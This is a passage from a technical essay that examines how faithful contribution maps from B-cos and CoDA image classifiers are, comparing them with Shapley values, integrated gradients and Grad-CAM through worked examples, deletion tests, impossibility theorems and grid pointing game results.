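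With B = 1, every row of the table would be (3, 0), which sums to 3. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) reports the same pattern for concept-based explanations. It compares adding a concept to a baseline, removing it from the full representation, and multiplying it by its gradient. The contributions add up exactly when the remaining computation is affine. Otherwise the methods may give different contributions, and the sums may be wrong. In the B-cos unit, the disagreement comes entirely from the cosine factor, which is also the source of alignment pressure.

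The designers have a better reply in that pressure toward alignment than in the appeal to the layers. In a single unit with B = 2, the length of the difference between the gradient and the effective weight vector, divided by the length of that vector, is the sine of the angle between weight and input. This ratio is 80% at a cosine of 0.6, about 31% at 0.95, and zero at perfect alignment. With the aligned weight (0.6, 0.8), the unit outputs 5, the contribution map and input times gradient are both (1.8, 3.2), and the Shapley values are (1.76, 3.24). If training aligned every unit this well, the choice of decomposition would hardly matter, and the claim by Groß and colleagues that B-cos decompositions have content beyond exactness would have a concrete meaning.

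Even here, deleting an input does not change the output by the amount the map assigns to it. The second input contributes 3.2, but removing it lowers the output by 3.92 because the remaining input vector no longer points in the direction of the weight vector. How well a real network's units align with their inputs on a given photograph has to be measured, and the discrepancies in its layers could compound or cancel.

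Contribution and influence can also differ in CoDA Nets, sometimes in the opposite direction. In a Dynamic Alignment Unit, the matrix B could pass on only the second input, and the matrix A could turn it into a weight on the first. Without a bias, and with the weight vector scaled to length 1, the input (3, 4) produces the weights (1, 0), the contributions (3, 0) and an output of 3. Deleting the second input removes the weights, and the output falls to 0. An ordinary linear unit with weights (1, 0) gives the same contributions for this input, but its output stays at 3 when the second input is deleted. An input with zero contribution can therefore be essential to the output, suppress it or have no effect on it. Training would discourage this unit because its weights align poorly with its input, but it would not rule out weaker versions of the effect.

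### Faithfulness as predicting interventions

For some researchers, these failures to predict deletions are failures of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the inputs or to internal variables, and a tolerance ξ. They set two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the change in the output under each intervention, with an error of at most ξ.
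- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states. Otherwise the observed change may only show how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike any it has seen.

On the example unit, the contribution map correctly predicts that deleting the first input will lower the output by 1.8. It also predicts that deleting the second will change nothing, but the output rises by 1.2. The map therefore matches both deletions only if the tolerance is at least 1.2, which is two thirds of the output. For the Shapley values, a tolerance of 0.6 is enough. Input times gradient is almost exact for the second input but overstates the effect of deleting the first by 1.152.

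No complete map could predict all three deletions perfectly. To predict the two single deletions, the scores have to be 1.8 and −1.2. These sum to 0.6, but deleting both inputs lowers the output by 1.8. Any pair of scores that are added together must therefore be wrong by at least 0.4 on at least one of the three deletions. This is because the inputs interact, and separate scores cannot represent an interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, and proposes using such scores instead.

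Madsen and colleagues also describe a case in which an exact sum does predict the effects of interventions. Their language model, Steerling-8B, writes the logit for each next token as a sum of contributions from concepts, such as a topic or a tone, plus a remainder that it reports separately. Because of this additive structure, the sum exactly predicts how editing a concept changes the logit (ξ = 0). A B-cos network's sum is equally exact, but editing a pixel makes the network calculate a new W(x), whereas editing a concept in Steerling-8B leaves the weights that connect it to the logit unchanged.

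Valid interventions are harder to make on photographs than on text. Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. A B-cos classifier with six color channels was never trained on pixels with zeros in all six, so its designers can reasonably object to using deletion to judge their maps. This objection weakens the evidence against the maps but does not supply evidence for them, because showing agreement requires testing them with a valid intervention.

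Madsen and colleagues' definition of an inherently interpretable model includes further conditions that favor contribution maps. One, nativeness, requires the scored variables to be part of the computation that produces the output, and pixels clearly are. Another, coverage, requires the scores to account for a stated share of the prediction, and a complete map accounts for all of it. The exact sum therefore establishes some of what the definition requires, but it does not establish agreement.

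People also want more from an explanation than agreement with the model. Suppose the first input is a signal plus noise, the second input is the noise alone, and a linear model subtracts the second from the first. For a signal of 1 and noise of 5, the input is (6, 5), the output is 1 and the contributions are (6, −5). These contributions correctly predict the effect of every deletion. But the second input has no statistical connection to the signal, so a reader who takes −5 as evidence against the class is mistaken. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values among the methods that give them importance. Böhle and colleagues designed alignment pressure partly to avoid this problem, by making weights resemble the signal rather than the difference between signal and noise.

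### Criteria that rank the same maps differently

Anyone who accepts the interventional view still has to choose the interventions. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this choice determines which map ranks best. A model has four inputs, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps using three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared error in a map's predictions of these drops. Sufficiency is the loss in the model's score from keeping only the two inputs the map ranks highest, and comprehensiveness is the loss from removing those two inputs.

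| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map does best on each criterion, even though the model is ordinary in that switching an input on never lowers its score. The first map exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one input, but its entries sum to 18, so it fails completeness. It is also a poor guide to which two inputs to keep, because the first input does little without the others.

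The same criteria give mixed results on the two-input B-cos unit. Infidelity under single deletions is 0.36 for the Shapley values, 0.66 for input times gradient and 0.72 for the contribution map. Any criterion that uses only the order of the scores rates all three equally, because each ranks the first input highest. Pixel-removal tests also use only the order, so they can miss errors in the size of the scores.

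Shanklin and colleagues put eight published criteria into a common form and find that they assume different meanings for an explanation. A map might be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of inputs, or a way of selecting the inputs that matter. The numbers in the map don't determine which of these it is. Their framework covers only criteria that compare the model's score on the original input with its score on altered ones. They mention a rival conception, in which an explanation might be faithful because the internal computation runs through it. The designers of dynamic-linear networks rely on something close to this conception, and a bad result on infidelity does not refute it. However, a map that is faithful in this sense is not guaranteed to predict how deleting inputs changes the score.

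An example from consumer credit shows what can go wrong when an exact sum is mistaken for a faithful explanation. In the United States, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only if both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the score exactly, splitting the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

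### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) generalize this concern in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They prove that an attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior if the method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Completeness must hold for every model in the class, relative to a baseline. Linearity means that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. The result applies to integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of approximations to Shapley values, among other methods.

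Suppose F and G are functions of one input x, and both are 0 at x = 0. F rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, while G rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions. But increasing x slightly raises F and lowers G, so the score does not determine which way the output will move. With several inputs, completeness alone would let a method shift scores between them, and linearity restricts that freedom. The theorems establish that such failures exist within a class of models, but not that a complete method fails on every network.

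Contribution maps only partly meet the assumptions. They are complete, but only for dynamic-linear networks and only relative to an input of zero. They are linear in a limited sense: if two such networks run side by side and their outputs are added, their maps add too. But linearity fails as a property of functions, because the same function can have different maps depending on how a network computes it. The example unit's function can have the map (1.8, 0) or (0.648, 1.152). Subtracting one version from the other gives a function that is zero everywhere. Linearity requires a map of zeros for that function, but the difference between the two maps is (1.152, −1.152).

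The condition on the class of models is doubtful too. If a network consists only of B-cos units, multiplying its input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The output therefore changes at a constant rate along the line from zero to the photograph, so it cannot rise and fall as G does. *Sum-of-Parts* describes the theorems as assuming complex functions with many linear pieces, which can vary much more freely along that line than these networks can.

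So the theorems do not cover contribution maps as they stand, and they do not prove that the maps are uninformative. They do apply to integrated gradients, which the designers compare against, on sufficiently flexible networks. But being exempt from the theorems is little evidence that a method is good, since a method is exempt if it lacks just one of the two properties. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, make this distinction for their own method, which ranks the internal components of a language model. They note that the theorems do not constrain it because it learns only an ordering, but they give more weight to the fact that it directly optimizes performance on the task in question, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

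Contribution maps have no such connection to a task. Alignment pressure rewards weights that resemble the input, and the training loss rewards correct classification, but neither rewards maps that predict how changing a pixel affects the output. The direct way to find that out is to change the input and run the model again. For the two-input unit, this takes one calculation at (3, 0), which returns 3.

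## What the grid pointing game shows

In the grid pointing game, researchers place several photographs of different classes side by side in one mosaic and measure how much of the explanation map for a class such as "goldfinch" falls on the goldfinch photograph. The photographs stay intact, unlike in tests that delete pixels. Böhle and colleagues adapted the game from an older pointing game when they presented CoDA Nets in 2021. It is also the main quantitative test of the maps in both B-cos studies, and the designers use it there to evaluate faithfulness.

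### How the score works

The mosaic has n rows and n columns, and no class appears in it twice. The network receives it as a single large image, which is possible because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, describe how the network then classifies each position of its final feature map separately and pools the results into one logit per class. Every photograph can therefore influence every logit.

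For the class shown in photograph i, the localization score of an attribution map is

Lᵢ = (positive attribution on photograph i) / (positive attribution on the whole mosaic)

Negative attribution counts as zero. A map scores 1 if all its positive attribution falls on the correct photograph. If the positive attribution is spread evenly over an n by n mosaic, the map scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 mosaic and about 0.11 for a 3 by 3 mosaic.

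Suppose a 2 by 2 mosaic shows a goldfinch, a bus, a teapot and a sheepdog. In the map for "goldfinch", the positive values add up to 60 on the goldfinch photograph, 20 on the bus, 15 on the teapot and 5 on the sheepdog. The score is 60/100, or 60%. It would stay the same if the bus photograph also contained negative values adding up to −50, if every value in the map were ten times larger, or if all the attribution on the goldfinch photograph moved from the bird to the sky behind it.

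The grid pointing game ignores where in a photograph the attribution falls, which is an advantage over tests with hand-drawn boxes. If a classifier recognizes a gondola partly by the water, the water is outside the box but still in the right photograph. However, the score cannot confirm any detail finer than a whole photograph, and fine detail is one of the main attractions of dynamic-linear maps. For example, the CoDA maps for peacocks highlight the eyespots on the feathers, which are too small for Grad-CAM to resolve, but a map that colored the entire peacock photograph evenly would score at least as well.

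The score mainly measures whether a map is specific to its class. If a method produces the same map for every class, its shares on the n² photographs add up to 1, so its average score is 1/n². Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, is such a method. It averaged 25% on 2 by 2 mosaics in experiments by Böhle and colleagues, the same score an evenly spread map would get.

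The localization score also depends on where a method sets its zero point, which puts RISE at a disadvantage. A pixel's value in a RISE map is roughly the average class score when that pixel is visible. If this average is 0.6 for pixels in the goldfinch photograph and 0.2 for pixels in the other three, the localization score is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.2) = 50%. Subtracting 0.2 from every pixel's value would raise the localization score to 100% without changing the pixels' ranking or adding information about the network.

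Researchers still use the test for post-hoc methods. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. This version gives credit only for pixels that provably stay among the most important when the image changes slightly.

### Smoothing before counting

Smoothing the map before the negative values are discarded can change the score considerably, because positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose the goldfinch photograph has two neighboring pixels with the values +5 and +4, the bus photograph has two with +10 and −9, and the rest of the map is zero. Without smoothing, the score for "goldfinch" is 9/(9 + 10), or 47%. Averaging each pair first gives 4.5 for both goldfinch pixels and 0.5 for both bus pixels, which raises the score to 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

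Smoothing makes sense for a map whose entries are supposed to add up, because the two bus pixels together contribute only 1 to the logit. But smoothing only cancels values that are close together. If the +10 and the −9 were in opposite corners of the bus photograph, the full 10 would still count toward the score.

In the B-cos studies, Böhle and colleagues smoothed maps by averaging over squares of 15 by 15 pixels on ImageNet photographs, which measure 224 by 224, and 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. In 2022 they smoothed all maps except those from perturbation methods such as LIME and RISE. In 2023 they left only Grad-CAM's maps unsmoothed, because their resolution is already much lower.

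This exception probably did Grad-CAM little harm. Grad-CAM sums its weighted feature maps first, so positive and negative evidence at the same coarse position has already canceled. Speckled maps benefit more from smoothing, and Rao and colleagues found that it significantly improved localization for some methods, including integrated gradients, on some architectures. Smoothing is therefore unlikely to explain why contribution maps score higher than integrated gradients, but checking this would require unsmoothed scores.

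### CoDA Nets

The CoDA experiments used 3 by 3 mosaics of images from CIFAR-10 and from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. On both, the contribution maps scored higher than every other method Böhle and colleagues applied to the same network. These included the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion with patches of several sizes. RISE and LIME were tested only on TinyImageNet because their default settings did not suit the very small CIFAR-10 images.

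Raising the temperature T and penalizing the entries of W(x), which both sharpened the maps, also raised the localization scores of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The maps of all these networks sum exactly to the output, so exactness cannot explain the differences in score. The differences fit the designers' account that alignment pressure makes the rows of W(x) more specific to their classes. The comparison with other methods therefore used networks trained for readable maps, with T set to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 6,400 on TinyImageNet.

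A further experiment tested alignment separately from exactness within a single network. Böhle and colleagues divided a conventional ResNet-56 classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, into five segments and replaced the last one to four with CoDA layers. Both kinds of layer are linear for a given image, so they could compute contributions to the logit from the pixels or from the feature maps at any depth. The contributions localized well when only CoDA layers lay between the feature map and the output, but the localization score dropped once the explained part included a ResNet segment.

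This is some of the best evidence that a linear form is not enough for good localization. The comparison is imperfect because ResNets also have bias terms, whose contribution is not attributed to any input. The replacement did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the hybrids reached 93.4% to 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for the original. On ImageNet, replacing the last five blocks of a ResNet-50 reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 71.4%.

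### B-cos networks

To test the first B-cos networks, Böhle and colleagues built 500 mosaics, each a 3 by 3 grid of photographs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with the exponent B, described earlier, they also compared exact maps with one another, and localization scores rose significantly with B. On each of the four architectures they tested on ImageNet, the contribution map scored higher than any post-hoc method on the same network and came close to the ideal score.

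The 2023 study covered more architectures and published average scores. The table below lists some of them. The scores for integrated gradients are derived from the published differences.

| Network | Mosaic | Contribution map | Integrated gradients on the same B-cos network | Integrated gradients on the conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3 × 3 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3 × 3 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
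| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 3 × 3 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 3 × 3 | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-152, 90 epochs | 3 × 3 | 91.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-152, 600 epochs | 3 × 3 | 85.3% | 41.1% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 3 × 3 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ViT-B | 2 × 2 | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 2 × 2 | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

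DenseNet-121's contribution maps scored 41.2 points higher than integrated gradients on the same network and 69.1 points higher than integrated gradients on the conventional DenseNet-121. The highest score was 93.4%, for the larger DenseNet-161.

A map that spreads attribution evenly over a 2 by 2 mosaic already scores 25%, so the gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks looks smaller than it is. If the scores were rescaled so that an even spread counted as 0 and a perfect map as 100, ResNet-50 after 90 epochs would score 89, ViT-B 66, and ViT-B with a convolutional stem 82.

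The stem consists of four convolutional layers that process the image before the transformer does. It raised localization by 12 to 17 points, depending on the transformer's size. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the stem supplies more meaningful features, so the first attention layers no longer mix patches that look alike but are unrelated. If they are right, the transformer without the stem scores lower partly because it does mix such patches, and its map may show this mixing correctly.

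Longer training had the opposite effect. ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points of accuracy when training went from 90 to 600 epochs, but its localization score fell from 90.2% to 86.2%. ResNet-152's localization score fell by 6 points. The longer schedule also used smaller image crops and several kinds of data augmentation, and the experiment does not identify which change caused the decline. The scores fell even though two of the augmentations blend pairs of training photographs or paste part of one into another, which might be expected to help a network keep the photographs in a mosaic apart. Both versions of ResNet-50 have maps that sum exactly to the logit, so the later network's map is just as accurate an account of the sum, but its contributions are less concentrated on the right photograph.

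### Grad-CAM's strong scores

Grad-CAM also does well in this game. Böhle and colleagues reported in 2022 that Grad-CAM and LIME often scored well on localization, though with high variance, and they noted Grad-CAM's strong performance again in 2023. They object that Grad-CAM explains only a small part of the network. That objection is fair, and Rao and colleagues found that some apparent differences between methods disappear when they all explain the same layers.

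Grad-CAM's low resolution, the other usual complaint about it, matters little when the target is a whole photograph. The last convolutional layer of VGG has 14 by 14 positions per photograph, so enlarging the map blurs attribution across a border only at the outermost positions. The game therefore doesn't penalize Grad-CAM for coarse maps or reward contribution maps for fine ones. Someone who only needs to know which broad region supported a class can often get a useful answer from Grad-CAM without replacing the classifier.

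Coarse maps can even have an advantage in other pointing games. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a game that counts a hit if the highest value in the map lies on the object. LIME gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same value, so thousands of pixels can tie for the maximum, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When the researchers instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, LIME lost most of its advantage, as did KernelSHAP, a related method based on Shapley values. When they averaged all maps over the same blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the leading methods moved closer together, and Grad-CAM was among the leaders on ResNet-50. The grid pointing game adds up attribution instead of looking for a maximum, so it does not have the same problem with ties. But Grad-CAM's result after averaging suggests that its good localization is more than a side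 effect of large, uniform regions.

### Same network, different network

When two methods explain the same network on the same mosaics, any difference in score comes from the methods. Contribution maps scored 92.1% and integrated gradients scored 50.9% on the same DenseNet-121 and mosaics, which supports the claim that contribution maps are more specific to their classes on this network.

An exact sum does not determine the explanation. If integrated gradients starts from an image of zeros, its map and the contribution map sum to the same logit, yet their scores can be 41 points apart. The two maps became identical at perfect alignment in the two-input unit of the previous section, and they would also be identical in a network made entirely of perfectly aligned B-cos units. The gap therefore means that the trained DenseNet is some way from that ideal, and that contribution and influence evidently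 differ in real networks too. The score measures how much each map concentrates on the right photograph, but not how well it predicts what would happen if the photograph changed.

The 69.1-point gap between the B-cos contribution map and integrated gradients on a conventional DenseNet reflects changes in both the network and the explanation method. Switching from the conventional network to the B-cos network while keeping integrated gradients raises the score from 23.0% to 50.9%, a gain of 27.9 points, or about two fifths of the gap. Switching to the contribution map then adds the other 41.2 points.

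Böhle and colleagues found that post-hoc methods generally scored higher on B-cos networks than on conventional ones, with Grad-CAM on VGG as an exception. One possible reason is that B-cos networks use more class-specific evidence, so any reasonable method will put less attribution on the wrong photographs. In the extended CoDA study, Böhle and colleagues also warned that when their own networks are compared with each other, a higher score might mean that one network had learned more robust and class-specific representations, not that the linear map explained it better.

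Comparisons across networks are still useful for choosing a classifier. A B-cos DenseNet with its own map localizes classes in mosaics far better than a conventional DenseNet with integrated gradients. This does not establish that integrated gradients misrepresents the conventional network, because a score of 23.0% could mean either that the method puts attribution in the wrong place or that the network's logits depend on the neighboring photographs.

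### Choosing the photographs

The game uses photographs that the network classifies correctly and with the most confidence. For each B-cos mosaic, the researchers drew a random set of classes and took the most confidently classified unused photograph from each. On ImageNet, 500 mosaics of nine photographs contain 4,500 in total, an average of 4.5 for each of the 1,000 classes.

This choice makes sense because if a network cannot recognize a goldfinch in a photograph shown alone, we should not expect its map for "goldfinch" to highlight that photograph in a mosaic. Böhle and colleagues point out that the score would be random if all the photographs received similarly low attributions. They also argue that the selection does not favor any method, because every method explains the same network on the same images.

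That argument works for comparisons within one network, but the selection limits what we can conclude from a score of 92.1%. In a B-cos network, a large logit requires weights that align well with the input throughout the network. Choosing the most confident photographs therefore tends to favor those with the best alignment, and the average photograph may well score lower. People also tend to want explanations when a classifier is wrong or unsure, and the game excludes these cases. In comparisons across networks, ranking by confidence can also select different photographs for each network.

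### Keeping only the strongest pixels

The 2023 study also calculated the B-cos scores using only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions, or about 11,300 pixels in a 672 by 672 pixel mosaic of 3 by 3 ImageNet photographs. The localization scores improved further, so the strongest contributions were in the right place even more reliably than the rest.

This is useful because people looking at a heatmap mostly notice its strongest colors. But a map that keeps only the strongest pixels no longer sums to the logit. Suppose the goldfinch photograph has a few strong pixels that contribute 60 in total, and the other three photographs have many faint ones that together contribute 40. The full map scores 60%. Keeping only the strong pixels raises the score to 100%, although the map now omits 40 of the 100 units of positive contribution.

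The designers, Böhle and colleagues, acknowledge that highlighting small contributions from other photographs "might be model-faithful" even though it lowers the score. By their own definition of faithfulness, the full map is the better explanation because it describes the whole sum. The shortened map's score is also not directly comparable with the scores of the post-hoc methods, whose maps kept all their pixels.

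### Sliding windows for transformers

A mosaic is a more unusual input for a transformer than for a convolutional network. The small filters of a convolutional network process ordinary image content except near the borders between photographs. In a transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer on, so a goldfinch patch can immediately receive information from the photograph of the bus. The game relies on the network extracting much the same features from a mosaic as from single photographs and classifying each part correctly.

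Böhle and colleagues applied their transformers to one part of the mosaic at a time, moving a window of 224 by 224 pixels, the size of one photograph, across it in steps of 112 pixels. A 2 by 2 mosaic measures 448 by 448 pixels, so there are nine window positions. Four windows contain exactly one photograph each, four contain half of each of two photographs, and the center one contains a quarter of each of the four. The researchers used 2 by 2 mosaics for transformers because of the additional computation this method requires.

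The windows prevent much of the exchange of information between photographs. Attention cannot carry information from the goldfinch to the bus in the four windows that contain only one of them. This makes the test fairer to the transformer, which people normally use on single photographs, but the score then describes nine separate applications of the transformer and not its behavior on the full mosaic. Comparing ViT-B with and without a stem is sound because both models went through the same procedure, but comparing ViT-B with ResNet-50 is harder to justify, even after adjusting for the number of photographs.

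### A perfect score from the wrong explanation

A method that ignores the classifier it is supposed to explain can still score 1 for every class if it uses a separate object detector that makes no mistakes. For the goldfinch class, the detector finds the goldfinch in the mosaic and the method colors that photograph. The map would be the same whether the classifier recognized goldfinches by their wing bars or by a watermark.

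A method can get a perfect localization score and satisfy completeness without being faithful. It could take the classifier's logit for "goldfinch", divide it equally among the pixels of the goldfinch photograph and put zeros everywhere else. If the logit is positive, the map scores 1 and sums exactly to the output, as completeness requires, but it contains no information about how the classifier reached that output.

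Contribution maps come from the matrices that the network's own layers compute, without any information about the borders between the photographs, and the training loss does not involve the mosaics. Linear maps do not guarantee good localization, since networks with B = 1, CoDA Nets with a low temperature and hybrids with ResNet blocks in the explained part all have them but scored lower. A high score therefore shows that, in a mosaic of confidently classified photographs, W(x)'s positive contributions to a class come mostly from the photograph of that class. This supports the designers' third premise, that training aligns the rows of W(x) with class-specific patterns. The game does not test whether those contributions predict the effect of changing a pixel.

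### A low score from the right explanation

A faithful map can also lose points. Rao and colleagues give an example of a mosaic with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly on its own. But in the mosaic, features of the dog in the lower right influenced the logit for the breed in the upper left, presumably because the breeds share simple features such as fur or the shape of an ear. An occlusion map for the upper-left breed marked both dogs.

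Suppose the upper-left dog contributes 6 to the logit for its class and the lower-right dog contributes 4 to the same logit. A map that shows both contributions correctly gets a localization score of 6/10, or 60%. A map that leaves out the lower-right dog scores 100%, so it ranks above the correct map even though it omits two fifths of the evidence.

Choosing confidently classified photographs reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99 in their experiments, reasoning that such photographs should contain little positive evidence for other classes. But a conventional classifier's confidence usually depends on the difference between logits. If a photograph of one breed has a logit of 12 for that breed and 6 for a similar one, and all other logits are negligible, the classifier is 99.75% confident in the correct answer, even though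 the photograph provides considerable positive evidence for the other breed. How often this happens depends partly on the training loss.

When a map for one dog also marks the other, the localization score is equally low whether the method made a mistake or the network used both dogs. DiFull is designed to remove this ambiguity.

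## Tests that control layer depth and cut off image regions

Rao and colleagues changed the grid pointing game in two ways. They applied every attribution method at the same network depth, so that no method had an easier task than another. In a separate test, they cut off all but one photograph in a mosaic from the logit they were explaining, so that any attribution to the disconnected photographs was certainly wrong. They ran both tests only on conventional networks, so the consequences for dynamic-linear maps are deductions.

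### Explaining the same layers

Grad-CAM has an easier task than integrated gradients because it usually explains only the computation after the last convolutional layer. The features it weights also represent larger and more class-specific patterns than pixels do, so they tend to be active in the right image regions even before weighting.

To even this out, Rao and colleagues split each network into two parts:

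logit = f_explain(f_pre(x))

They treated f_pre as fixed preprocessing and applied each method only to f_explain, using the features from f_pre as its input. If the split is at the input, f_pre does nothing and the method explains the entire network, while a split at the final convolutional layer leaves only the classification head to explain. They tested VGG11 and ResNet18 with splits at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, using 500 mosaics of 2 by 2 ImageNet photographs for each network.

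At the input, positive attribution from integrated gradients and input times gradient was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the final layer, both methods localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly at the input, where it highlighted edges in all four photographs regardless of class, and its median score was below the 25% that an evenly spread map would score. In 2023, Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in seven networks. The two gradient-based methods improved steadily with depth, and Grad-CAM did poorly except near the final layer.

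On ResNet18, the agreement at the final layer follows almost entirely from the architecture. The network averages its final feature maps over all positions and then applies a linear classifier, so the logit is a linear function of those features. The gradient for each feature map is therefore the same at every position, and Grad-CAM's averaging does not change it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also reduces to feature times gradient. The three maps should therefore differ only in their negative values, which the localization score ignores. The agreement on VGG11 is more informative because its classification head is non-linear.

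Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score back through the layers. It localized well at every depth, including the input, when most layers passed the score back in proportion to positive contributions only. Rao and colleagues varied γ, the extra weight that positive contributions receive. Localization at the input was poor with γ at 0.01 or below and good with higher values. Their explanation is that ignoring negative contributions carries the signs from the final layer, where localization is easy, back to the pixels. A method can therefore localize well at the input by leaving out part of what the layers computed. Contribution maps keep the negative weights of every layer, so their high scores need another explanation.

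### Smoothing integrated gradients

Rao and colleagues also tried to improve the noisy maps at the input by smoothing them. They replaced each pixel's attribution with a Gaussian-weighted average over the surrounding K by K pixels, using a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG11, localization improved as K increased. With K = 257, smoothed integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though the integrated gradients explained the whole network.

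Smoothing also made integrated gradients score high and low on the same mosaics as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between final-layer Grad-CAM's localization scores and those of each method at the input.

| Method at the input | Network | Unsmoothed | K = 33 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
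| Integrated gradients | ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient | ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The correlation on VGG11 peaks at 0.80 when K = 129. It is 0.71 at K = 257, the width at which integrated gradients overtook Grad-CAM. These correlations compare scores, so they show that the two methods tend to score well or poorly on the same mosaics. They are weaker evidence that the maps themselves agree, and they don't show whether either map is correct.

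Rao and colleagues suggest why smoothing works. In a ReLU network, input times gradient gives each pixel's exact contribution to the logit, apart from the biases. If the network's features depend mainly on small areas of the image, summing the contributions over an area of about that size approximates the area's total contribution. In one mosaic with a dog and a wolf, the unsmoothed map for the dog concentrated on both animals. After smoothing with K = 129, only the dog kept positive attribution. On this explanation, the speckled map of a ReLU network contains reasonable totals for each region, but large positive and negative values at neighboring pixels make them hard to see.

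### Why batch normalization matters

On ResNet18, smoothing improved integrated gradients about as much as on VGG11 but had no systematic effect on input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization, which ResNet18 uses and VGG11 does not, caused this difference. A batch normalization layer subtracts each feature's average over the training data, rescales the result and adds a learned bias.

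Suppose two features both have the value 4 and the next layer gives each a weight of 1, so together they add 8 to its output. If their averages are 3 and 5, subtracting the averages leaves 1 and −1, which cancel, and the biases have to supply the 8. One feature now counts for the class and the other against it. The sign of a contribution no longer shows whether the feature supports the class, because that information is now in the biases. Input times gradient does not assign the biases to any pixel, so averaging its values over a region cannot recover the biases' contribution.

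Rao and colleagues checked this by smoothing input times gradient on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization. Wider kernels brought no systematic improvement there either. The architecture is otherwise the same, so batch normalization is the likely cause, but the experiment does not separately test the explanation about signs. Integrated gradients may avoid the problem because the output difference it divides among the pixels includes changes in the overall bias term b(x) as units switch on or off along the path.

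### What remains of the advantage

These results support the designers' criticism that Grad-CAM scores well because its task is easier. Contribution maps explain every layer and score at least as well as Grad-CAM.

The advantage over integrated gradients is less certain. Böhle and colleagues smoothed the integrated gradients maps over squares of only 15 by 15 pixels, much narrower than the kernels that worked best on VGG11. Both studies used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Wider smoothing might close part of the 41-point gap between contribution maps and integrated gradients on the B-cos DenseNet-121. It could also raise the scores of integrated gradients on conventional networks, so some of the apparent benefit of switching to a B-cos network may depend on how the researchers processed the maps.

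Input times gradient is a particularly useful comparison because, as Böhle and colleagues note, it is what the contribution map would be for a piecewise linear network. On VGG11, it localized poorly pixel by pixel but much better after wide smoothing, while B-cos maps localize well after narrow smoothing. This fits the idea that alignment pressure reduces cancellation between neighboring pixels and that removing biases keeps the sign of a contribution meaningful. Most B-cos networks both add alignment pressure and remove biases, so the comparison cannot show how much each change helps.

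Wide smoothing also removes fine detail. At K = 257 the standard deviation is about 64 pixels, more than a quarter of a photograph's width, which would blur out a goldfinch's wing bar. Rao and colleagues describe a different trade-off, which depends on the layer where a gradient-based method computes its attributions. Attributions computed near the input explain more of the network and show finer detail than those computed near the final layer, but they often localize worse. Contribution maps seem to avoid this trade-off, since they explain the whole network, localize well and keep their fine detail, although the grid pointing game does not test whether that detail is right.

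### Cutting off the photographs

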